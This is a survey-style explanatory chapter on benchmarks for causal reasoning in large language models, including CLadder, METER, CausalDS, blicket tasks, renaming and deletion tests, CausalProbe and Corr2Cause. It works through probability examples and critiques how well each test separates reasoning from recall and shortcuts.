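Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, tested the ability in the top row. They used a standard collection of paired variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which variable affects the other. Earlier algorithms tried to work this out from measurements of the two variables. GPT-4 saw only the variables' names and chose the right direction 97% of the time.

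GPT-4 showed an impressive amount of causal knowledge. But it did not use the measurements, so the result does not show that it could find the causal direction between two variables nobody had written about. Clarke and colleagues similarly criticize early tests of everyday causality, which they say conflate causal knowledge with causal reasoning.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built CLadder to test the reasoning part. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), they started from causal diagrams and formal queries at all three levels of Pearl's ladder. A program that follows the rules of causal inference computed the correct answers, and they translated the questions into English to produce 10,000 items. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) adds that every variable has two possible values and the diagrams cover common situations such as confounding. Each question comes from an SCM, so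 its answer is certain.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works through a formal question in this style. In an imaginary world with no unmentioned causes, a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the alarm clock. The husband sets the alarm with probability 0.77. The alarm rings with probability 0.76 if he sets it and 0.26 if he does not. The question is whether the alarm is more likely to ring than to stay silent.

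$$P(\text{ring}) = 0.76 \times 0.77 + 0.26 \times 0.23 = 0.645$$

The answer is yes. This question is about association, but the same world can be used for questions at the other levels. Nothing in that world affects whether the husband sets the alarm, so there is no confounder to correct for, and the alarm has a 76% chance of ringing if he is made to set it and a 26% chance if he is stopped.

A counterfactual question could ask how much of that 50-point difference would remain if the wife behaved as she does when he has not set the alarm. With $H$ for the husband, $W$ for the wife and $A$ for the alarm, the answer is

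$$\sum_w \big[P(A{=}1 \mid H{=}1, w) - P(A{=}1 \mid H{=}0, w)\big]\,P(w \mid H{=}0)$$

This calculation depends on how often the wife acts in each case and how often the alarm then rings. The model also has to weight the wife's possible actions by how likely they are when the husband does nothing.

GPT-4 correctly answered 62% of CLadder's yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half. Recent models score above 90%, though shortcuts make that figure hard to interpret. It is also hard to compare with human performance. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that the questions require a college statistics class and pen and paper. An average adult might do no better than GPT-4 did.

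### Reading a passage

Li and colleagues' test, METER, requires no arithmetic. It has 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions, one for each of three levels. Because all three questions use the same passage, a lower score at a higher level cannot come from a harder passage. One passage describes a man whose blocked artery has cut off blood to part of his heart. The damage grew during the four hours the blockage went untreated.

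| Level | Pearl's version | METER's version | Question about the heart patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often do two things occur together? | What cause or effect does the passage report? | What caused the loss of blood supply? |
| 2 | What would the probabilities be after an intervention? | What would a new action lead to? | What will happen if doctors reopen the artery? |
| 3 | What would have happened in this case, given its noise terms? | What if a past event had been different? | Would there be less damage if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening? |

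The bottom level differs most, because Pearl's involves no causes, while METER's requires the reader to find one in the text. METER's upper levels aren't based on an SCM, so the answer can't be calculated. The correct option is the outcome that the people who checked it judged to follow most sensibly from the passage.

Li and colleagues started from four existing collections of texts in which annotators had marked causes and effects. Many of the annotations were single words, such as "impact" and "destroyed", so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand them into full descriptions. To make it harder for models to answer from memory, they asked three models whether each pair was causally linked without showing them the passage, and kept only the pairs for which all three answered no. This filter and human checks removed over 90% of the pairs, leaving 6,372.

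Gemini 2.5 Pro then helped write the questions and wrong options. It also wrote the right answers for all but the first level, where the right answer was the marked cause or effect. Each question has four wrong options, which can contradict the passage, add something it does not support, reverse cause and effect, or state a true but irrelevant fact. Undergraduates with a background in language technology edited the results and threw out the bad ones.

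| Accuracy without worked examples in the prompt | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Guessing would score 20%. Worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, still well below the human score. Model size matters much more at the upper levels. The 32B version of Qwen3 scores barely higher than the 4B version on causal discovery, but 18 points higher on each of the other two levels.

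The drop from the first level to the third fits Pearl's ladder, but it may come partly from how Li and colleagues made the questions. For the first level, someone marked the answer in the passage. Gemini wrote the third-level answers about events that never happened, so more of them may be debatable. People agreed with the answer key 91% of the time, which suggests that this doesn't explain the whole drop. But the human sample was five undergraduates answering 100 items, and their background was similar to that of the students who edited the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also no longer the newest models.

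The models' mistakes differ by level. On causal discovery, Gemini 3 Flash's most common error was choosing a true but irrelevant detail (46% of its mistakes). On counterfactuals, half of its mistakes were claims that the passage does not support. An example would be the claim that reopening the artery would halve the man's risk of death, because the passage gives no such figure.

To find where such errors come from, Li and colleagues analysed how information flows inside small open models. In 500 passages, they marked the evidence a reader needs for the answer. They then computed a saliency score, which estimates how much the information passing from one token to another at a given layer matters to the output. When Qwen3-4B answered causal discovery questions correctly, the average score from the evidence to the option it chose was 0.169. When it answered incorrectly, this fell to 0.125,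 and the score from irrelevant text rose from 0.095 to 0.126. On counterfactual questions, the score from the evidence was low for both right answers (0.110) and wrong ones (0.099).

They suggest that at the upper levels the models use the question and their own background knowledge, and neglect the passage. Consistent with this, repeating the evidence as a separate item in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points. But right counterfactual answers had a lower evidence score than wrong discovery answers, so a low score can't be the cause of wrong answers. The score might simply reflect how the options are worded. The answer to a discovery question describes an event from the passage, so it is likely to share more words with the passage than a counterfactual answer, which describes an event that never happened.

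### Analysing data, and declining to answer

Analysts usually have to work out causes from a table of records and some idea of where the records came from, rather than read them in a passage. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models on this task. A program draws a random SCM and generates data from it. A language model turns the SCM's diagram into a story about a real field, such as farming or medicine, and the story is then checked against the diagram. The model under test reads the story, writes code to analyse the data, and saves its answer in a file. Since the SCM is new each time, the model cannot have seen the answer before.

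In one story, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both whether a farmer irrigates and how much the soil erodes, but nobody has measured it. The task is to name the variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, or to say that the effect cannot be estimated.

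The soil is a confounder, but nobody can adjust for it because it is missing from the data. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so economists would call it an instrument. They often use instruments to estimate effects, but they have to add an assumption, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The diagram does not include such an assumption, so the effect is not identifiable, meaning that more than one value fits the diagram and the data. An analyst who had the hospital's treatment and recovery figures but no record of severity could not identify the treatment's effect either.

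Many tasks also withhold some of the true values. In the hospital example, the analyst might get three unreliable test scores for every patient but the true severity for only a small group. This does not change whether an effect is identifiable, but it makes the size of the effect harder to estimate.

Leban and colleagues ran twelve models three times on each of two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in proportions taken from real datasets. The hard exam has 200, with more questions about identifiability and much noisier measurements. The overall score combines all kinds of error, so lower is better. The pass rate covers tasks with a single right response, even if that response is to decline to answer.

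| Model | Realistic exam: score | Pass rate | Hard exam: score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.211 | 96.1% | 0.733 | 90.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.268 | 72.8% | 0.559 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.275 | 78.7% | 0.963 | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.281 | 73.5% | 0.639 | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.294 | 68.6% | 0.627 | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.560 | 81.0% | 1.416 | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.662 | 59.2% | 1.594 | 47.4% |

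The pass rates on the realistic exam come from only about 34 tasks, so each task changes a rate by about three percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 failed some of these tasks because its provider's safety system refused them. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues first removed any scene that triggered a refusal from that model.

Every model recovered the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. Errors began at the next step, deciding whether the diagram and data determine the answer. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not. Models usually made this error because the story included an instrument like the subsidy. Some models correctly answered nearly every answerable question but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

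Models were also overconfident in their estimates. Each was supposed to give a range that would contain the true effect 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it less often. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow. This is the main reason GPT-6 Astra came fourth on the hard exam despite making the best decisions.

GPT-6 Astra's pass rates are good evidence that a current model can apply the rules of causal identification to cases it has not seen. The leaderboards include no human analysts, so they cannot show how a trained statistician would compare.

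### Choosing the experiments

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and models collect their own data, whereas CausalDS provides data that has already been collected. They used a version of the blicket detector, a machine that switches on for some objects and not others, and renamed the objects "nexioms" so that fewer participants would recognise the task. A model trained on text about blickets may still have recognised it.

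Two of the four objects control the machine. Depending on the rule, it switches on with either of them or only with both. The participant puts any combination of objects on the machine, sees whether it lights up, and stops when ready. With 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules, there are 32 hypotheses at the start. An answer counts only if both the set and the rule are right.

Suppose only A and B affect the machine. Under the "either" rule, testing the four objects one at a time is enough to identify them, because A and B each light the machine alone and C and D do not. Under the "both" rule, no object lights the machine alone, so after the same four tests, any of the eleven sets of two, three or four objects might still be the one that is needed.

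Four tests can establish the "both" rule, although Samiei and colleagues conclude that it requires more evidence than the "either" rule. A participant can start with all four objects on the machine and remove a different one for each test. Under the "both" rule, the machine goes off without A and without B, but stays on without C or without D. No version of the "either" rule fits those results. The two problems are mirror images, and the "both" rule is harder mainly for someone who starts with single objects, as most people and models did.

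The study included 306 adults recruited online. A third of them chose their own tests, with 51 people for each rule. Six models each had 24 runs per rule.

| Found both the objects and the rule | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose their tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
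| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under each rule. When it succeeded under the "both" rule, it used an average of 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for the people who succeeded. However, its 24 runs were less varied than the 51 people, because they consisted of six arrangements of the objects, each repeated four times with the randomness in its output set to zero.

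The other adults did not control the evidence they saw. One group watched a recording of someone else's tests. Another proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the "both" rule, 69% of the people who chose their tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw other results. Proposing tests apparently did not help people who couldn't see the results of those tests, and may have hindered them.

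### What "human-level" can mean

Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally stay below "top human" performance under the "both" rule. Their top humans are six people for each rule, selected for their perfect scores, so no model can beat them. GPT-5 scores higher than the average participant on this task.

Whether a model matches human accuracy depends on which people were tested. METER's human scores come from students who had studied language technology and answered carefully chosen questions, while the blicket scores come from adults recruited online. Presumably, a trained statistician would outscore both groups on CausalDS, and many of the adults recruited online would not know how to approach the questions.

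"Human-level" can also mean giving the correct answer, which is a different standard because people reliably get some causal questions wrong. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared four models with 48 New York University undergraduates on one such case, in which two independent causes share an effect. In one of their stories, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Participants rated the likelihood of one variable from 0 to 100, given the state of one or both of the others.

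The stories give no probabilities, so there is no single correct number, but correct judgements have to follow certain patterns. If the causes are independent, learning that a society is highly urbanised should not change how likely it is to have little interest in religion. But if we already know that mobility is high, learning that the society is highly urbanised should make low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation can already account for the mobility. This is called explaining away.

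How much explaining away is correct depends on what else might be going on. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, model the chance that the effect does not occur as

$$P(E{=}0 \mid C_1, C_2) = (1-m_1C_1)(1-m_2C_2)(1-b)$$

where each $C$ is 1 if that cause is present and 0 if not, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes, and $b$ is the chance that the effect occurs without either of them. Suppose that each cause is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8, and that the effect has occurred.

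| Chance of the effect without either cause | First cause is present, given that the second is absent | First cause is present, given that the second is present | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 54% | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% | 12 points |

The students showed only about 10 points of explaining away. They also broke the independence rule by treating one cause as more likely when the other was present. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not do it at all. The 2026 study extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most explained away more than the students did and kept the causes independent. Giving the variables meaningless names made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest model. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier report on the larger comparison,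 singles out OpenAI's o3 for keeping the causes perfectly independent.

The models follow the stated rules more closely than the students do, but that does not necessarily mean they reason about causes better. Neither group was told whether to ignore causes that the story leaves out, and Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that people allow for such causes more than most models do. As the second row of the table shows, someone who thinks that mobility often rises for other reasons should explain away only a little. The students' slider also started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle. Their failure to keep the causes independent is harder to justify, though it would make sense if they suspected that something unmentioned affects both. Such suspicion is useful in a real hospital, where the records are always incomplete.

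A system could also be human-level in the sense that it makes the same mistakes as people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested for this by giving 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with a choice of two endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, since the soup is not on the stove, but most people say warmer.

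People chose the intended answer 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Gemma 4 12B scored only 61%, but its pattern of errors was the closest to people's. Across the types of scene, its preference for the right ending correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Like people, it did worse when told that a painting was north of Ali than when told that a city was, although neither fact changes when Ali turns around.

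Changing one irrelevant word could greatly change people's answers. When asked about coffee on the table, 79% said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Inattention does not explain this, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when shown the same questions again, and some defended them.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching, in people as well as in models. They do not deny that people can reason abstractly, and they note that someone who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake. Part of the stew result may be a sensible reading of an odd story, though. People drink coffee at a table, but stew suggests cooking, and there is little reason to mention the stove unless Ali is heating the stew. A participant who assumes that Ali moved the pot has therefore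 made a reasonable guess. The guess still depends on the particular food, which supports Studdiford and Lupyan's main point.

They also looked for the source of the human-like errors in the models' attention heads, the separate units that together carry out an attention step. They patched the heads one at a time and found that some responded to changes in content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, and others to changes in structure, such as replacing north with south. Switching off the heads most sensitive to content made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to structure had less effect than switching off heads at random.

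This is evidence about why a model that is often wrong makes human mistakes. It is weaker evidence about a model that is usually right, and Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect the best performers. It also doesn't show that people's brains work the same way, since a model trained on human writing could learn human expectations about stew in some other way. But the human results weaken a common argument against models. If changing "coffee" to "stew" can turn most people's right answers into wrong ones, a model that fails after a similar change may still be reasoning as well as people usually do.

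## Altered questions as a test for recall

If a model answers a causal question from memory, a change that makes the memory useless should lower its score. Researchers have tested for this by renaming the variables, deleting part of the question, or asking about events more recent than the model's training data. It is hard to find a change that prevents recall and shortcuts without also making the question harder, or impossible, for a model that reasons.

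### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose a question gives the hospital's full records and asks whether the treatment helps. A model might follow any of four procedures:

- A: compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group, then weight the groups by their share of all patients.
- B: compare the raw recovery rates of treated and untreated patients.
- C: recall that medical treatments usually help, and say yes.
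- D: compare the raw rates and give the opposite answer.

A model could easily learn D from textbook exercises on confounding, because the raw comparison in these exercises tends to be misleading.

In the original records, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (58% against 72%), although treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points within each group. A, C and D all give the right answer, so this item exposes only B.

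In an altered version of the hospital question, the treatment harms patients but looks helpful. Doctors treat severe patients with probability 0.2 and mild ones with probability 0.8. Severe patients recover with probability 0.4 if treated and 0.5 if not, and mild patients with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.9 if not. The treatment lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups, but 72% of treated patients recover, compared with 58% of untreated ones. C gets this version wrong, but D is right again.

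D fails only on items where the raw comparison gives the correct direction of the effect. In the simplest such item, doctors treat every patient with probability 0.5, so there is no confounding, and the recovery probabilities stay the same as in the original. Treated patients then recover 70% of the time and untreated patients 60%, and this difference of 10 percentage points is the true effect.

| Procedure | Helps, looks harmful | Harms, looks helpful | Helps, no confounding |
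|---|---|---|---|
| A: adjust for severity | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: compare raw rates | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| C: treatments help | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| D: reverse the raw comparison | Yes | No | No (wrong) |

The unconfounded item is the easiest of the three, so someone writing a hard test might well leave it out. A model that used D would then get full marks.

A passes all three items, but so does the rule mentioned earlier of looking only at the severe patients. Adding items can exclude the rivals that somebody has thought of, but it can't exclude all rivals. The philosopher Ned Block gave the general argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any conversational test of that length only by looking up replies. In the same way, a list of the right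 answers would pass any finite test.

A language model has too few parameters to store such a list for every version of the question, but this limit doesn't rule out B, C and D, which are all simpler than A. Altered questions are most useful when they target simple rules that a model could plausibly have learned.

### Renaming the variables

The obvious way to detect a model that answers from recall is to hide that the question is about medicine. In Caliper, published in June 2026, Yu and Zhou replaced variable names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, but left the probabilities and the causal diagram unchanged. A model that works from the diagram and the probabilities should give the same answers to both versions.

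They started with 1,500 questions from CLadder, the test whose questions a program generates from causal diagrams. Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, had these average scores:

| Level | Original names | Placeholders | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

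Yu and Zhou argue that if placeholders simply made questions harder, scores would have dropped at every level. But the models scored only 51% on association with the original names, which is close to chance for yes-or-no questions, so that score could hardly drop. The same problem affects a further check, on CLadder questions whose variables already have made-up names. Replacing those names made no difference on average, which fits the idea that the models had relied on familiar words. But one of the five models answered "no" to every intervention question in this set, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the rest scored near chance.

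The gap for interventions is more convincing. All five small models did worse with placeholders, as did eight of nine larger ones, whose average gap was 6.7 points. Among the small models, the gap was widest for questions about average treatment effects, at 10.7 points. These questions most resemble claims a model would have read, such as "smoking causes cancer". By topic, the gap was 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking. Yu and Zhou attribute this to models' strong beliefs about such topics, but a story about penguins had a gap of 18.5 points, and models seem unlikely to have strong beliefs about penguins.

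So the names helped these models. It is less clear whether the models can reason without them, because they had no chance to write out their working. The researchers measured only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. Few people could weight the groups in the hospital example in their heads either. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had a gap of 3.2 points on the same task, although about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer.

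Some of the renaming also went wrong. In one question, patients assigned a drug treatment have a 29% chance of freckles, against 30% for other patients. Assignment raises the chance of taking the drug from 18% to 59%. The question is whether taking the drug makes freckles more likely. The correct answer is no, because freckles were slightly rarer in the group where far more patients took the drug. In the version with placeholders, "drug treatment" becomes "X1 X2" and "freckles" becomes X3, but the last sentence is about the chance of X2, so the question has no sensible answer. In another, "drinking coffee" becomes "X2 coffee" in the last sentence, while the earlier sentences still say "drink coffee". These examples come from an appendix on items with unusually large drops in confidence, so faults may be rarer elsewhere. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the bad grammar but argue that it can't be the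 main cause, since the gap varies with the level and topic of the question. Part of that variation again comes from the near-chance scores.

The largest gaps come from two tests of everyday causal judgement. CRASS has multiple-choice questions about counterfactuals, and e-CARE covers everyday causes and effects. These tests have no stated causal diagram, so the researchers replaced every noun with a placeholder. The nine larger models then fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. For example, a question about whether a vase would have broken if it had fallen on a pillow instead of a stone floor becomes one about whether an X1 would have broken if it had fallen on an X2 instead of an X3 X4. Even a perfect reasoner would fail, because the original question depends on knowing what vases and pillows are like. On e-CARE, models changed from right to wrong 21% of the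 time when two nouns or fewer were missing and 37% of the time when eight or more were. One would expect this increase from lost information as well as from lost word associations.

Renaming also can't detect shortcuts that ignore names. A model that compares the first two probabilities in a question can do so just as well when the variables are called X1 and X2. This matters for newer models, because there is good evidence that names no longer make much difference to them. Clarke and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the original CLadder questions and let it reason first. It scored 94.1% on questions with nonsense names and 95.2% on those where the causal relations contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary ones. Procedure C would do badly on questions that contradict common sense, so the remaining possible shortcuts are rules like B and D, which use the numbers.

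### Practice on the same generator

Test-makers worry about contamination, which is when test material gets into a model's training data. A model can't have memorised the answers to questions generated after its training, but if it has seen thousands of older questions from the same generator, it may have learned the patterns they share.

Clarke and colleagues read CLadder's code to find these habits. In the part of the test labelled easy, each story has fixed directions of effect, so a model that recognises the story can often answer without using the numbers. The part labelled hard reverses those directions. In questions about collider bias, two independent causes share an effect, and the model is asked whether one cause affects the other. It never does, so the answer depends only on whether the question is worded with "affect" or "not affect", even though the program calculates a correlation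 and prints it in the question.

To see how much practice helps, the researchers fine-tuned four open models on published CLadder questions and tested them on 9,866 new ones. The training rewarded only the yes-or-no answer, with no written working. The models' accuracy started between 52% and 64%. It exceeded 80% for all four after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues interpret this as a sign of superficial learning. They are probably right, because a larger model should learn a difficult calculation faster.

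This shows what exposure can do, but not whether a particular commercial model has been exposed. CLadder has been public since 2023, copies are widespread online, and AI companies rarely publish their training data. Clarke and colleagues cite another group's report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in the style of CLadder without being asked. This suggests that o4-mini was trained on CLadder, but a model trained on a test could still have learned to do the calculations.

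### Deleting what the answer needs

A model that answers correctly without the necessary information must be using something other than that information. Clarke and colleagues first deleted the background conditions and the causal diagram from the questions, separately and together. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

They conclude that the models weren't using the diagram. This may be right, but a good reasoner might not need the diagram. If a question gives recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment, along with the share of patients whose cases are severe, a statistician can guess which calculation the writer had in mind, because those numbers reveal much of the missing diagram.

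Deleting probabilities from the questions is a stricter test. The researchers expected accuracy to fall to 50% when the first probability, the second or all of them were removed, but models stayed 11 to 21 points above that. The collider questions, whose answers don't depend on the numbers, can't explain much of this gap. They make up 432 of the 9,866 questions, so a model that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 52%. Most of the advantage must come from other clues, such as the story or the wording.

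This doesn't show that models use these clues when the numbers are there. A doctor who has to say yes or no about a treatment without data will probably say that it helps, but may calculate when given the data. Similarly, a model could follow procedure A on the complete question and fall back on C when the deletion makes A impossible. A model capable of formal causal reasoning could therefore still beat chance after the deletion if it has another way to guess, although Clarke and colleagues write that it should not. A better design would let the model reply that the question has no answer, as CausalDS does.

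They also removed single tokens, and these results are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but its accuracy fell to about zero when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On an almost identical question, its accuracy was 8%, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised it to nearly 100%. Procedure A would not behave like this. These questions were about overall probabilities, a type on which GPT-5.2 scores 75% when it answers immediately and 99% when it reasons first. The fragility seems specific to immediate answers, but nobody has reported the same experiment with reasoning switched on.

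### What GPT-5.6 Sol gets right

If shortcuts explain high scores on CLadder, models should do best on the questions where shortcuts work best. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, allow a rough check of this. The random forest sees only surface features of the text, so its scores show how well shortcuts work.

| Type of question | Random forest | Sol, immediate answer | Sol, reasoning first |
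|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 65.6% | 93.2% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |
| Whether to adjust for a variable | 62.2% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% |

The scores mean different things in different rows. Sol's 99.1% on average treatment effects is weak evidence of reasoning, because just comparing two numbers is enough to score 97%. The collider row may measure whether a model can ignore a misleading correlation, or only whether it notices the word "not". The adjustment row is the closest to the hospital problem, since its questions are about whether to compare raw rates or go case by case. It has only 74 questions, so Sol's scores could be off by five or six points and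 the forest's by about eleven.

The row for deterministic counterfactuals is the most informative. These questions involve no probabilities, only rules such as "the room is dark if either of two things happens". The forest does no better than guessing here, while Sol scores 93.4% when it reasons first. On collider bias, the forest does well but Sol gets almost a third of the questions wrong. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have found the shortcut there, which is about the simplest in the test.

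This pattern does not fit Clarke and colleagues' view that learned shortcuts most likely explain strong models' scores, but it doesn't vindicate Sol either. A model that understood collider bias would not score 70% on questions in which one cause never affects the other. The counterfactual questions may also have shortcuts that the forest's features are too crude to pick up.

A second test, CounterBench, is an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. When Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, every GPT model, including Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. They see this as a failure to generalise from CLadder. But the random forest scored 79.1%, and the four open models scored between 59% and 72% after training on CLadder. CLadder's shortcuts apparently also work on CounterBench, so Sol should have scored higher if it had been using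 them.

GPT-3.5 and a model three years newer also get the same score, which is odd, especially since the newer one does so well on CLadder's counterfactuals. When very different models all score 50%, the prompt or the answer key could be the problem. Reading what Sol wrote before its one-word answers would be a good first check.

### Questions from recent news

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to ask about events after training ended. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 from articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between January and April 2024. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with some background from the article. The hard version includes invented cause-effect pairs as wrong options.

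They tested four models whose training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023, and compared the scores with three existing tests.

| | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Texts from before 2011 | Texts from before 2020 | Written by ChatGPT | News from 2024 | News from 2024 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
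| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge from its parameters or the text it is given. At level 2, it can also deduce causal relations that are new to it. They conclude that these models reach only level 1, because their scores are lower on newer material.

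The table doesn't support this very well. COPA and e-CARE are both old, but Claude 3 Opus scores 13 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA, and only about 10 points lower on the easy version of CausalProbe than on e-CARE. CausalNet is newer than e-CARE, yet three of the four models do better on it. The tests evidently differ in difficulty for reasons other than age. A more informative comparison would have used questions made in the same way from articles published in 2020, which the models could have seen, alongside the questions from 2024.

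Faulty questions account for some of the errors, but probably not most of them. The researchers gave 260 of the hard questions to volunteers, three per question. At least two of the three agreed with the answer key on 232 questions, or 89%. On those 232, Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3%, only a little better than before. In a trial with 20 questions, 17 volunteers averaged 87%. Whatever the reason, people were clearly better than these models at identifying causes in the news.

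Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the material was new to the models by looking at each text's least likely tokens. The method assumes that unfamiliar text contains more words to which the model assigns a very low probability. For Llama 3, the least likely tenth of tokens had an average negative log-likelihood (higher means less probable) of 16.6 in COPA and 9.0 in the easy version of CausalProbe. The researchers took the lower number as a sign that CausalProbe was new, but under the method's own assumption it suggests that CausalProbe was more familiar than COPA. Given the dates, the articles probably were new to the models, and GPT-3.5's predictable prose might explain the low number.

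A new article can also describe a familiar kind of event. If a drought raises food prices in 2024, a model can answer from what it has read about earlier droughts. Chi and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. Their test is also less reliable for any model trained on text from after April 2024, since that model may have read the articles.

### Relabelled diagrams

Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2024, uses no real-world knowledge. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then gives a hypothesis about a causal relation between two of them. The hypothesis counts as valid only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list.

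Suppose that A and B each correlate with C, but not with each other. If these are the only variables and every causal link shows up as a correlation, just one diagram fits: A and B both cause C. "A causes C" is therefore valid. Now suppose that all three correlate, but A and C become independent once we know B. Three diagrams fit:

- A causes B, which causes C.
- C causes B, which causes A.
- B causes both A and C.

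"A causes B" is true only in the first, so it is not valid.

About 85% of the proposals are invalid, and a model that always said no would have 85% accuracy. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of valid proposals to which it says yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Fine-tuned models did very well on this test but much worse when the wording changed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) recounts the original results. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 94.7 on the standard questions and 55.5 on paraphrases. A fine-tuned GPT-3 dropped from 85.5 to 47.0 when the variables had different letters.

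Relabelling the variables is a better test than removing nouns from everyday questions, because it removes no information. "A and B cause C" simply becomes "X and Y cause Z". A model that fails after the change was relying on the letters. The letters may have been useful because of how Jin and colleagues built the test. Their program drew arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow that order, "C causes A" is never valid, and a model can reject it without reading the list.

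Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tried reasoning models, with no fine-tuning. A single prompt described a standard algorithm for the problem and asked the model to apply it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6 and OpenAI's o3-mini 66.3, compared with 29.1 for GPT-4 in the original study and about 20 for random answers. They next split the algorithm into four prompts:

1. Connect all correlated variables, then remove the link between any two that the list declares independent.
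2. Find common effects, like C in the first example.
3. Work out the direction of as many remaining links as possible.
4. Check the proposal against the result.

With this help, o3-mini reached 83.8. Its output was almost perfect for the first two steps and got worse after that.

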